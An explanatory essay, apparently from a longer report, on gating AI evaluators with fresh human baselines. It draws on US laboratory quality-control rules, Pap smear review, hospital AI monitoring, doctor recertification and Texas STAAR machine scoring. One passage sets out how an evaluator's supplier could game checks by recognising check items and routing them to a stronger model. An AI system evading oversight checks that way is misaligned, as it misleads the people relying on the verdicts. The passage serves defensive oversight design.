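
An expiry date is useful only if something stops the evaluator's verdicts from taking effect once the date passes. Clinical laboratories in the United States have worked under such a rule for decades. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) govern tests on human samples such as blood and tissue, and the detailed rules are in part 493 of title 42 of the federal regulations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, enforces these rules and can take away a laboratory's certificate.

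### From first use to a failed check

Under section 493.1253, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, a laboratory must show that a test works before it reports any patient's result. For an unmodified test that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy and precision, and that the manufacturer's "normal" values suit its patients. A laboratory that modifies a test or builds its own must establish the figures itself. An LLM judge running a company's own prompt is more like a test the laboratory built itself, so the model provider's published agreement figures can't replace the company's first 300 human verdicts.

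The laboratory must then verify its calibration at least every six months by running materials of known concentration, covering the bottom, middle and top of the range, through the instrument (section 493.1255). It must also do this after a complete change of reagents, after replacing a critical part, and when its daily controls drift for reasons it cannot find. The company's fresh human sample is similar, with an expiry date and a list of changes that trigger a new one. The laboratory may skip the check after a reagent change if it can show that the change does not affect results, much as the company can re-score stored answers after a small prompt edit.

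Under section 493.1256, the laboratory generally runs at least two control materials, such as a positive and a negative one, on each day of patient testing. Staff must treat the controls like patient specimens and may not report patient results until the controls are within limits.

For the company that grades 100,000 answers a month, the evaluator would score 200 anchors each morning while software holds the day's 3,300 verdicts. If an unchanged evaluator departs from its stored verdict on 2 percent of anchors because its output is partly random, and the gate closes at eleven changed verdicts, a false alarm occurs about once a year. A change that flips 10 percent of verdicts would have a 99 percent chance of closing the gate the same morning. Where a day's delay does no harm, as with exam marks, the company can also hold each day's verdicts until the next morning's anchors pass, so that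 verdicts affected by a sudden change during the day are not released.

Many laboratories use tighter limits. In a 2021 worldwide survey summarised in *Internal quality control*, 59 percent rejected any control more than two standard deviations from its mean. With two controls a day, a healthy instrument would exceed that limit on about one day in eleven. Staff who see so many false alarms may repeat the control until it passes. Repeating it is dangerous because a faulty instrument that fails 80 percent of the time will pass at least once in three tries 49 percent of the time.

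When a control fails, the laboratory must evaluate every patient result from the failed run and every result since the last acceptable run (section 493.1282). CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), which guides inspectors, adds that the laboratory must find and correct the cause before it resumes testing. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, a review, gives the same order, in which the laboratory stops the output, repairs the fault, and then looks for wrong results it has already released.

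### When the reference is a human verdict

A laboratory's reference is usually a material of known value, such as a vial of serum with a stated amount of glucose. A technician can run it quickly, so the law can require it every day, and a failure normally puts about a day's results in doubt. The company's human sample takes about a week to grade. Its daily anchors are quick to run but detect only changes in the evaluator, so any other problem can go unnoticed until the next fresh sample, and the review of past verdicts may cover months.

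The human verdicts may also be wrong, so the company should look at its trend scoring before it blames the evaluator for a failed check. However, a fresh sample consists of real work, whereas laboratory controls can behave differently from patient samples because manufacturers process them. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* names this difference as a cause of both false alarms and missed errors.

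Even in laboratories, the "known" value is sometimes a consensus. In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores their answers. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* allows the correct value to be the average of the participants' results, with outliers removed. A laboratory that shares an error with most participants therefore passes. If the company compared an evaluator only with other AI judges, the evaluator could pass in the same way.

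The rules are stricter when the reference is a human judgement. In the annual test for people who read cervical smears, the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least three pathologists to agree unanimously on every slide. A biopsy must also confirm any slide that shows cancer or its precursors. This makes the answers trustworthy but leaves out the slides on which experts differ. The company could select anchors this way, but its fresh sample has to include ambiguous answers because the evaluator will have to judge them in use.

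### A failure worked through

Suppose the company's evaluator passed a check on answers from 1 March. On 20 April the company cut its refund period from 60 days to 30, and nobody told the team that maintains the rubric. That change should have ended the baseline, but nobody ended it, and the anchors could not reveal the change.

The next check uses 300 answers from 1 June and allows eight errors. The results arrive on 10 June and show 21 errors. Fifteen of them are among the 30 refund answers in the sample, where the evaluator passed promises of 60 days. The other 270 answers contain six errors.

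The gate blocks the evaluator from further use. The evaluator has issued about 330,000 verdicts since 1 March, including those issued while people were grading the sample. Having people re-grade them all would cost $6.6 million. The law requires a laboratory to evaluate all results since its last acceptable run, but not necessarily to repeat every test. The company can divide the verdicts into groups based on what it knows about the fault.

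**Refund answers since 20 April.** There are about 17,000 of these, and half the verdicts are probably wrong, though a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from 31 to 69 percent. The company has to decide whether to withdraw them now or after re-grading. Suppose that leaving a wrong verdict in place costs 5 dollars and withdrawing a right one costs 1 dollar in needless messages to customers. If *q* is the share of wrong verdicts, immediate withdrawal is worthwhile when

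$$5q > 1 \times (1 - q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Even 31 percent is well above one sixth, so the company withdraws all 17,000 at once. It then corrects the rubric and has the evaluator score them again. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* quotes a similar requirement from the 2012 edition of ISO 15189, the international laboratory standard. The laboratory must reject the suspect results, then re-examine the samples once it has corrected the error and verified performance. To verify the corrected evaluator, people read about 120 of the refund answers, which should include roughly 59 bad ones. If the evaluator catches all the bad ones, it probably misses fewer than 5 percent of bad refund answers. This check costs about 2,400 dollars.

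The remaining 313,000 verdicts can stand for now, because the six errors in 270 suggest that about 2 percent of them are wrong. But that estimate is biased low, because the company calculated it after setting aside the worst topic. The company should draw another 300 of the remaining answers from the whole period since 1 March, at a cost of 6,000 dollars, and apply the original pass mark.

The look-back is harder when errors are spread over all topics and nobody knows when they began. If the error rate has risen from 2 to 10 percent, the company can check 100 stored answers from the middle week of the period. Six or more errors suggest that the change had already happened, so the company next checks the middle of the earlier half. If there are fewer, it checks the middle of the later half. Four rounds narrow 15 weeks to one and cost 8,000 dollars. Each round has up to a 6 percent chance of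 selecting the wrong half, so the company should confirm the date with larger samples from before and after it. The method also assumes one lasting change. At a 10 percent error rate, the share of wrong verdicts is below one sixth, so the company would re-score the affected answers before withdrawing any.

When a laboratory finds errors in results it has reported, it must promptly tell the person who ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep both versions. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, from Croatia's society for laboratory medicine, also call for laboratories to label both reports clearly and count such withdrawals as a measure of quality. The company can follow the same steps to correct a customer's answer or a student's mark, but correcting a verdict doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. A company that trains on its evaluator's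 scores should therefore keep a copy of the model from the date the evaluator last passed its check.

### Reopening the gate

The company can reopen the gate for refund answers once the corrected evaluator passes its check, and for other topics once the second sample passes. CMS can similarly limit a laboratory's certificate to exclude one specialty and let the laboratory continue its other work.

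A laboratory that has lost certification through repeated proficiency failures must wait at least six months and pass two consecutive testing events before CMS will consider reinstating it. Requiring two consecutive passes would also be reasonable after an evaluator's second failure. On the 300-item test, an evaluator with a 5 percent error rate would pass twice in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a 2 percent error rate would do so 72 percent of the time.

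The new sample must not contain answers that the team used to repair the evaluator. If the company suspects that a narrow failure was bad luck and wants more data before changing anything, it should add the new errors to the old ones and apply a pass mark for the combined sample. Discarding the first result would give a bad evaluator a second chance to pass.

### What happens while the gate is shut

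Laboratories have to plan for this, since their procedure manuals must describe what staff do if a test system stops working. Like a laboratory with a broken instrument, the company can do the work by hand, use another instrument or report nothing.

Human grading is the safest option, but at the pace Singh and colleagues reported, ten graders can judge only 100 to 150 of each day's 3,300 answers. They could grade all the answers about medicine doses, about 33 a day, and perhaps a hundred others. If they also have to grade the new baseline, even that is too much.

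A second evaluator can handle the full volume if it has its own valid baseline. Under section 493.1281, a laboratory that runs the same test on two instruments must work out twice a year how their results relate, and CMS expects written limits on acceptable differences. A similar comparison would add little work for the company, because both evaluators can score the same 300 human-graded answers at each check. The backup should run on a different provider's model, because one unannounced update could otherwise disable both. The company should also record which evaluator issued each verdict, since two evaluators can both pass even if one grades more strictly than the other.

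The remaining option is to issue no verdict. A laboratory that cannot report on time must decide, based on the urgency of the test, whether to notify the people waiting. An exam board can announce that marks will be late. A company running a live chatbot has less time because a customer is waiting, so it must either send the answer unchecked or pass the conversation to a person. If it holds the answers instead, blocking the evaluator for a week leaves 23,000 of them in the queue.

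### Overrides

The laboratory rules give staff no general power to report results while controls are failing. A laboratory can follow a different procedure only if the health department has approved it as providing testing of equivalent quality. The laboratory director must ensure that staff report results only when the system is working properly. The director may delegate this task but remains responsible for it.

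A company will probably need some way to override a block on an evaluator, because a doubtful verdict is occasionally better than none. If the evaluator screens messages for signs of a medical emergency, turning it off could be worse than letting it run with a known weakness. The person who decides whether to override the block should not be responsible for the deadline or the product that needs the verdicts. Each override should cover a named group of items and end automatically after a day or two.

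The record of an override should show who approved it, when and why, what the failed check found, and which verdicts were issued as a result. CMS expects a corrected laboratory record to show the old result, the new one, the date and the initials of the person who made the change, and it does not allow pencil or correction fluid. A log that nobody can edit afterwards would serve the same purpose. Every verdict issued under an override should automatically be included in the next review of past verdicts. If overrides become routine, the check only monitors the evaluator and no longer blocks its use.

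### Gaming the check

Laboratories know which samples come from a proficiency testing programme, so they could take special care with them. The rules therefore require the staff who normally run a test to process these samples with their regular work, using the same method and number of repetitions as for patients. The analyst and the director sign a statement confirming this. Laboratories may not discuss results with one another before the deadline.

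Laboratories also may not send proficiency samples to another laboratory. This ban overrides the principle of equal treatment, so a laboratory that routinely sends certain patient specimens elsewhere for confirmation must stop before that step with a proficiency sample. Wadsworth Center's *Proficiency Testing Requirements*, New York State's guidance, warns laboratories to be extremely careful because staff following their routine could break the rule by accident.

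Under an earlier version of the rules, as the HHS Departmental Appeals Board explained, CMS had to revoke the certificate of any laboratory that intentionally referred a sample. In a 1999 case described by HHS, the federal health department, CMS decided to revoke a laboratory's certificate for at least a year and stop its Medicare payments. The present rules distinguish between cases:

- If a laboratory reports another laboratory's results as its own, or refers samples a second time, it loses its certificate for at least a year. Its owner and operator may not own or operate any certified laboratory for at least as long.
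- If it obtains the other laboratory's results before the deadline but does not report them, CMS suspends or limits the certificate for less than a year.
- If no results come back before the deadline, the laboratory keeps its certificate but pays a fine and must train its staff.

An evaluator's supplier could cheat in similar ways. It could recognise the check items and send them to a stronger model, or run the evaluator several times on each item and take a majority vote. Voting helps less than with independent human graders, because runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, but it could improve the results enough for the evaluator to pass.

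The company can draw its human sample from verdicts the evaluator has already issued, a defence that proficiency programmes lack. Neither the supplier nor the evaluator can give those items special treatment, because the company chooses them only after the evaluator has scored them. The company therefore needs to disguise only the anchors.

The people who run the check can still distort it, for example by skipping it in a bad month. Under the laboratory rules, a laboratory that fails to take part in a testing event scores zero, unless it had suspended patient testing, gave notice in time and took part in the previous two events. A laboratory must also stay with its chosen programme for a year before switching, which makes it harder to look for an easy one. The company could adopt both rules, and it should forbid anyone to remove "ambiguous" answers from the sample after seeing the evaluator's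 verdicts.

### Delay and pressure on the pass mark

The main objection to blocking an evaluator's use is that it hurts people who did nothing wrong, and that managers will respond by making the check easier. Laboratory experience partly supports this. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* reports that up to 35 percent of all measurements can be controls, while laboratories reject fewer than 1 percent of runs. Critics call the system too complicated and expensive, and surveys show that many laboratories apply its recommended statistical rules only partly or not at all. Laboratories also set many of their own control limits, so a manager under pressure can loosen them.

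A laboratory can't loosen the pass marks for proficiency testing, because regulations set them. The company can get some of the same protection by letting only people outside the product team change its pass mark, and only for future checks.

It can also reduce the pressure by matching the strictness of the requirement to the harm an error could do. The laboratory rules, for example, set the pass mark at 80 percent in bacteriology but 100 percent for blood groups, where an error can kill a patient who needs a transfusion. Laboratories that perform only certain simple "waived" tests have no routine inspections, though CMS can still inspect them after a complaint.

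The consequences of failure can also increase in stages. A person who fails the yearly test on cervical slides keeps working and is retested within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must have every slide that person reads re-examined. After a third, the person must stop reading slides until they have completed at least 35 hours of training and passed another test.

For the company, a graded gate might look like this:

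| Verdicts on | When the baseline expires or fails | Who grades in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback forms | Verdicts continue for up to 30 days with a warning label | The same evaluator |
| Ordinary customer answers | Verdicts stop for the affected topics, or for all topics if the cause is unknown | A second evaluator with a valid baseline |
| Medicine doses | All verdicts stop at once | People |

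Having people grade the dose answers costs about 660 dollars a day, compared with 66,000 for the whole workload. The company can therefore afford a false alarm on that topic, and managers have less reason to weaken the check where it matters most. However, each topic with its own gate needs enough human verdicts for a separate pass or fail, and a general sample of 300 does not contain enough for rare topics.

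Grading by stakes also tempts teams to describe their verdicts as low-risk to avoid the strict gate. The health department, not the laboratory, decides which laboratory tests are simple enough to waive. A company should likewise have someone who does not depend on the verdicts decide which ones are low-risk.

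## What periodic human rechecks have achieved in practice

Laboratories, hospitals, medical boards and exam programmes have rechecked people and machines for years. Their experience can provide evidence on whether a human baseline finds errors and, separately, whether fewer people come to harm as a result.

### Cervical smears: a second look at one negative in ten

A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a trained reader examines under a microscope for cancer or the changes that precede it. If the reader calls an abnormal slide negative, the woman may go years without treatment. Section 493.1274 of the laboratory rules in eCFR therefore requires US laboratories to re-examine slides from at least 10 percent of the cases their readers called negative. A supervisor or another experienced reader does this before the laboratory reports those results. The laboratory selects cases at random but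 must also include some from women with a higher than average risk.

The share of missed abnormalities that such a review corrects is

$$c \times s$$

where *c* is the share of the missed slides that end up in the review and *s* is the chance that the reviewer spots the abnormality. In a purely random 10 percent review *c* is 0.10, so the review can correct only about a tenth of the misses, however good the reviewer is.

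Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 smears, 500 of them abnormal, and its readers miss 50 of the abnormal ones. They call 9,550 slides negative. If a reviewer rechecks a random tenth of those, the sample will contain about five of the missed cases, and a reviewer who spots 80 percent of abnormalities will catch about four. The other 46 or so women will be wrongly told that their smears are normal.

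Better selection would help a great deal. If the laboratory could pick a tenth of the slides that contained half of the misses, the same reviewer would correct 20 misses. The reviewer would also correct 20 by looking quickly at every negative slide, even if they spotted only 40 percent of the abnormalities.

In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap 300 QC, a machine that scored Pap smear slides people had already called negative and picked out the most suspicious for review. In trials, its selection contained more missed abnormalities than a random selection of the same size. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review, and clinical risk criteria* (Tavares, de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) found that a rapid look at every slide before the full reading exposed more misses than either a random 10 percent review or a review of slides from high-risk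 women.

A targeted review needs weights, and it can also miss errors if a machine selects the slides. Abnormal slides that look normal to both the machine and the first reader may never reach a reviewer.

#### Checking the readers

The random review is more useful for assessing readers than for catching errors on individual slides. Laboratories must use it to set each reader's maximum workload, which they reassess at least every six months.

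Suppose a reader examines 6,000 smears in that time, 300 of them abnormal. A careful reader misses 5 percent of the abnormal slides and a poor one misses 20 percent. With the same reviewer as before, the 10 percent review would find about one miss by the careful reader and about five by the poor one. If the laboratory investigates any reader with four or more misses found, it will investigate the poor reader 71 percent of the time and the careful one about 3 percent.

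The most serious abnormalities are too rare for the review to reliably detect a reader who misses them. If only 30 of the 6,000 slides contain them, a reader who misses 20 percent of those has a 62 percent chance of going six months without the review finding any of the misses. Reviewers' attention could also easily slip, because they know a colleague has already called every slide negative, and in the earlier example they would find something on only about one slide in 240.

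The company that grades 100,000 answers a month is in a similar position. Its sample of 300 finds about 15 of the 5,000 bad answers that its evaluator passes each month, so correcting those 15 leaves almost all of them in place. The check is worth doing only if the company acts on what it learns about the evaluator.

#### Starting from the disease

When a woman is newly found to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report.

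These slides are much more likely than average to contain a missed abnormality, but by then the disease has developed. The reviewer also knows how the case turned out, which can make a faint abnormality look more obvious than it was. After a customer reports a harmful answer, a company could run a similar check by having people re-grade earlier answers on the same topic.

No study appears to have measured whether the 10 percent review prevents cancer. The rule covers every US laboratory that reads smears, so there is no obvious comparison group. Cervical cancer also usually develops slowly, and laboratories often find on a woman's next smear what they missed on the last one, which makes the effect of any single recheck hard to see.

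### Radiology AI: monitoring that mostly caught technical faults

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitors 17 AI algorithms it built for its own radiologists. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, although one that measures body composition accounts for nearly 80 percent of the runs. Most of the algorithms outline organs or process images, so they are not AI evaluators, but hospitals also need to know whether their output is still right.

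Mayo began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Software sends daily alerts about technical failures, staff look at trends each week, and every algorithm has an annual review. These checks found several problems:

- The weekly run count of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero. Someone had changed the description attached to a series of scans, so the routing software no longer recognised it.
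- A prostate algorithm also fell to zero runs, after a change in the hospital's technical systems. Mayo retired it because another model could do the job.
- An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. The annual review traced the failures to large images with thin slices, which new scanners often produced. Each failure meant that specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19.
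- Radiologists' responses to the body-composition results suddenly jumped. One new user had been responding to them by mistake while looking for the results of a different algorithm.

None of these discoveries required anyone to judge whether an AI output was correct. Counting was enough to raise the alarm.

Mayo has much less information about accuracy. Specialists review and correct the output of four algorithms, and radiologists can accept, send back or reject the output of another four. Staff look at the output of the other nine, but no system formally records their decisions. Mayo saves the final human-corrected outlines for only three of the 17. Cook and colleagues don't report whether any algorithm's accuracy changed over time, or whether monitoring improved patients' health. The clearest benefit is speed, because radiologists used to discover missing results while trying to finish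 a report.

A human baseline can miss routing failures like these because the company draws its 300 answers from those the evaluator has graded, which excludes any answer that never reached it. If a software change stopped sending Spanish answers to the evaluator, its agreement with people might even rise. The company could detect this with very little effort by comparing the number of answers produced each day with the number of verdicts for each language.

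#### What other hospitals do

Mayo may be ahead of most hospitals. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024. Most of their AI projects were not yet fully in clinical use. The most common form of monitoring was comparing the AI's results retrospectively with the radiologists' written reports. Interviewees said they lacked time for this and had trouble getting colleagues to record errors consistently. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58 percent of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

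Comparing the AI with the written report is convenient because the report already exists. But if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report, the two will agree too often, as expected from the experiments on automation bias.

#### When the radiologist leaves

Even this imperfect check depends on a radiologist writing a report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a system in which AI would report normal films on its own and pass the others to people. The system is attractive in the United Kingdom, which has 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs and where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Such a system is currently illegal there because a human operator must sign off every report.

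Hospitals find many reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one reading of a film with another. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits are no longer available for films that no radiologist reads. They doubt that staff reports of harm could replace the audits, since staff rarely report problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read and report a random selection of the films the AI called normal.

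Suppose the AI examines 100,000 films, of which 30,000 are abnormal. It flags 99 percent of the abnormal films and clears half of the normal ones, which is within the range of published results. It then clears 35,300 films in total, including 300 abnormal ones. A random sample of 300 cleared films would contain two or three of these misses on average. If the AI's detection rate fell to 97 percent, the sample would contain seven or eight. A hospital that investigated whenever a sample contained six or more misses would detect the decline about three-quarters of the time. If the rate were still 99 percent, about one sample in 22 would cause a false alarm.

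As with the smears, rechecking 300 films is enough to show that the AI has become much worse, but it would correct very few of the AI's mistakes. Nash and colleagues have only proposed this sample, so there are no results yet.

They also warn that radiologists who see only films the AI has flagged may lose their sense of what a normal film looks like. Reading the same sample of cleared films could help by giving radiologists practice, as blind re-grading does for a company's graders.

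### Doctors who must recertify

Research on doctors' certification can provide more evidence about harm, because some doctors had to recertify while similar colleagues did not. The American Board of Internal Medicine certifies US internists, who specialize in adult medicine. Those certified before 1990 hold their certification for life, but those certified later had to renew it every ten years, which included passing an exam.

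Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues used this difference in *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs* (JAMA, 2014) to compare internists first certified in 1991, who faced the renewal requirement from 2001, with those certified in 1989, who were permanently exempt. The main outcome was how often their older patients were hospitalized for conditions that good outpatient care can often keep under control.

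These admissions rose from about 38 to about 62 a year per 1,000 patients in both groups as the patients aged. After adjustment, the increase differed by 0.1 per 1,000 between the groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. The requirement is therefore unlikely to have reduced such admissions by more than about 3 percent. Yearly costs per patient grew by 167 dollars less in the group whose doctors had to recertify, or about 2.5 percent of the average cost. Gray worked for the board that runs the exam, so bias in favour of the exam is unlikely to explain why the study found no benefit in admissions.

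In the same issue of JAMA, *Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification and Ambulatory Patient Care Quality* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 105 internists at four US veterans' hospitals on ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control and bowel cancer screening. Doctors with time-limited certificates did no better or worse on any measure than those with unlimited ones. The study was small, and the veterans' health system reminds doctors about many of these tasks, which would tend to hide differences between individuals.

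#### Later studies

Later research has found that doctors who recertify, or who do well on the exam, give better care on some measures. Gray and colleagues (2018, *Annals of Internal Medicine*) studied internists who had first certified in 1991. Those who kept up their certification scored a few percentage points higher on several measures, including regular blood-sugar tests for patients with diabetes. But conscientious doctors may be more likely both to recertify and to order the tests, so recertification itself may explain little of the difference.

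A 2021 study by Gray and colleagues in *BMJ Open* is more relevant to harm. It followed older patients who saw a doctor about new symptoms that carried a risk of misdiagnosis. The doctors had all recently sat the recertification exam. Patients of doctors who scored in the top third on diagnostic questions had 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits over the next 90 days than patients of doctors in the bottom third. They also had fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions.

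These results suggest that the exam measures something important to patients, but there is little evidence that requiring doctors to take it makes them better. The two findings are compatible because a test can be accurate without improving the people who take it.

The 2014 studies tested the effect of having to take a recertification exam, but not what happens when failing it stops a doctor from working. Recertification rarely removes anyone from practice, because certification is separate from the licence to practise. Doctors who fail or skip the exam can usually go on seeing patients, though some hospitals and insurers insist on certification. This distinction is more encouraging for AI evaluators than for doctors. An evaluator doesn't study because a test is coming, so a gate can help only if someone repairs or replaces an evaluator that fails.

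### Exam scoring in Texas

Texas probably has the closest working example of a recent human baseline for a machine grader. Since December 2023, a computer program has scored the English-language short answers and essays on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The program, which isn't a large language model, learns from answers that people have scored. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the program scores every answer first, and at least 25 percent then go to trained people, whose scores replace the program's.

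A quarter sounds like a large audit, but most of it is not random. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the breakdown for 9.69 million answers on the reading tests. About 72 percent kept the program's score. People scored the rest for these reasons:

| Why a person scored the answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| The program had low confidence in its own score | 16.4% |
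| Unusual wording or an unusual combination of scores | 2.3% |

The random check of about 930,000 answers serves as the human baseline. The human scorers do not see the program's score, and the pass marks depend on how often human scorers agree with each other. On short answers, for example, the program's rate of agreement with the human score must be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate of agreement between two people.

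On the full random sample, the program met this standard on every question. It matched the final human score on an average of 87.1 percent of short answers, while two human scorers matched each other on 84.8 percent. Essays are harder to match exactly because they have more possible scores. On the two parts of the essay mark, the program's score was identical to the final human score 49 to 61 percent of the time, and most of the other scores were one point apart.

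These figures are slightly too high because each season the state retrains the program on part of the random sample and then rescores every answer, including those used for training. The state also tested the program on answers it had held back from training. The program matched the human score on 87.8 percent of these short answers, but one tenth-grade question fell below the standard, with 77.0 percent agreement compared with 84.1 percent between human scorers. Even this test was probably easier than normal scoring, because the answers available for retraining were mainly ones on which two human scorers had agreed.

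The random check also leaves out answers that are blank, too short or mostly copied from the reading passage. The program gives these an automatic zero without sending them to people. They made up about 10 percent of essays in spring 2024. If the rule for copied text also caught essays that quoted heavily but legitimately, the random check would not find the mistake.

The agency says that when a comparison fails, it pauses scoring, reprograms the software and rescores the affected answers (Seamon, 2026, *Making the Grade*). The published results for spring 2024 don't show how well this procedure works, because every question passed on the full random sample.

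#### Why requested rescoring is not a random audit

School districts can also ask for a person to rescore an answer. Requests about reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026, The Texas Tribune). The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, or about 21 percent of the number of requests.

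The 21 percent figure does not apply to all scores, because districts choose which answers to send and have reasons to choose those whose scores look too low. The state charges a fee for each request but waives it if the score changes, so a district saves money by sending only the answers whose scores are most likely to change. It also gains most from sending the answers of a student who is a point or two short of passing.

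Menchaca reports that corrections doubled between 2025 and 2026 while requests tripled, which implies that the success rate fell from about 31 to 21 percent. This fall is consistent with districts sending the most doubtful scores first and then less doubtful ones, though a change in scoring quality could also have contributed.

Rechecks by people would raise some scores even if the program had no faults, because human scorers disagree with one another. In spring 2024, two human scorers gave different marks on about 24 percent of short answers worth two points. If half of those differences were upward, a second human reading would raise about 12 percent of such scores. A success rate of 21 percent on answers that districts picked because they looked underscored is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the program is defective.

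Rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading answers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), which carries a version of the Tribune's article. Nobody requested a second reading of most answers, so this figure leaves out any errors in them. In the random check of 2024, the program and the human scorers differed on about 13 percent of short answers.

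| Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| 21 percent of requests led to a higher score | Answers that districts considered correctly scored |
| Under 0.5 percent of all answers changed | Errors that no district questioned |
| 13 percent of short answers differed in the random check | Automatic zeros |

Of the three, only the random check can estimate how often people would give a different score to the answers it covers.

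#### What the 58 percent means

Computers had originally scored 58 percent of the answers behind the raised scores, and people had scored the other 42 percent. The program scores far more answers than people do, so its larger share doesn't mean it makes mistakes more often.

The state does not appear to have published the program's share for 2026. In spring 2024 it was about 72 percent. If the share was similar in 2026, and program-scored and human-scored answers were equally likely to end up with a raised score, about 72 percent of the raised scores should have come from the program. The actual share was 58 percent. To compare the two rates, divide each group's share of the raised scores by its share of all scoring:

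$$\frac{42/28}{58/72} \approx \frac{1.50}{0.81} \approx 1.9$$

Answers scored by a person were nearly twice as likely to have their scores raised as answers scored by the program.

This doesn't show that the program is more accurate than people either. The state sends people the answers that are difficult for the program to score, many of them on the border between two scores. The scores for such answers are more likely to change on any second reading. Districts might also have requested rescoring for a larger share of one group than of the other. To make a fair comparison, the state would have to publish the number of requests for each group, or rescore a random sample from both.

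After the program began scoring in December 2023, the number of students who received a zero for writing rose sharply, and critics blamed the program. State officials said that many of the students were retaking the test after failing it. Either the program or the retakes could have caused the increase, and determining which would require human scores for a random sample of the answers that received zeros.

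#### Whether students were better off

Rescoring has corrected marks and sometimes the ratings of whole schools. Texas grades its schools from A to F, based partly on test results. After Arlington's school district appealed over writing scores, six of its schools gained a letter grade and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

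When Dallas sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, 35 percent came back with better results. For some students, the correction came too late to prevent harm. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) describes students who waited for weeks after the school year ended, believing they had failed and might have to take a remedial class or miss out on sport. A rescore also helps only the student concerned, so a student with an equally underscored essay in a district that didn't ask for rescoring keeps the lower mark.

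The state's own annual review avoids that unfairness because it does not depend on requests. In 2026 experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams for errors in a different kind of question, which students answer by typing a word, number or short phrase. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 students, or 1.7 percent, received extra credit. The scoring program had graded none of these answers, so other ways of scoring need rechecks too.

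Scoring all the essays by hand would cost an extra 15 to 20 million dollars a year and need four to five times as many scorers, according to the state. That is two to three dollars for each of the roughly seven million answers that the program scored alone in spring 2024. Hand scoring might treat borderline answers more consistently, but human scorers would still disagree with one another.

### Finding errors and preventing harm

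| Recheck | Does it find errors? | Does it prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 10 percent of negative smears | Yes, but it misses about nine in ten of them | Unknown; no comparison of cancer rates |
| Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic | Yes, mainly technical faults | It probably reduces delays; no results for patients |
| Recertification of doctors | The exam identifies doctors whose patients do worse | No measurable fall in avoidable admissions, slightly slower growth in costs |
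| Random check in Texas | Yes, except among automatic zeros | It corrects the sampled scores; no study of wider effects |
| Requested rescoring in Texas | Yes, where districts ask | It corrects marks, sometimes after the harm is done |

A recheck prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The laboratory reviews the selected smears before reporting them, so an error caught in the review is corrected before the woman receives her result. In Dallas, a student with a wrong result receives the correction weeks later. People outside the sample benefit only if the recheck leads to a better reader, a repaired program or a review of more past results. None of these studies followed every step from the recheck to its effect on the people it was meant to protect.

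Testing whether rechecks prevent harm would require comparing similar systems with and without them. An organisation with 40 AI evaluators could choose 20 at random for quarterly human checks and recheck the others only after known changes. It would count the bad decisions that later came to light in each group, using evidence such as refunds that never arrived. It should leave out evaluators that handle dangerous subjects such as medicine doses, because withholding checks from those would be hard to justify.

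The number of evaluators in such a trial matters more than the number of verdicts, because a recheck can help only after something has gone wrong. If each evaluator has one harmful change every ten months, as in the earlier cost example, each group of 20 would have about 24 such changes in a year. A company with a single evaluator would have about one, even if that evaluator graded millions of answers.

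## Whether human baselines can keep scalable oversight from drifting

In scalable oversight, AI evaluators often check other AI evaluators. One grades the work, a second grades the first one's reasoning, and newer versions replace both. The case for tying such a system to a recent human baseline has four premises:

1. Evaluators that check one another can share an error.
2. Only information from outside the system reveals a shared error.
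3. People can supply that information.
4. A sample of their verdicts is enough.

There is good evidence that evaluators share errors. Whether people can catch those errors depends on the task, and the evidence on this is weakest for difficult tasks, where scalable oversight matters most.

### Evaluators that certify one another

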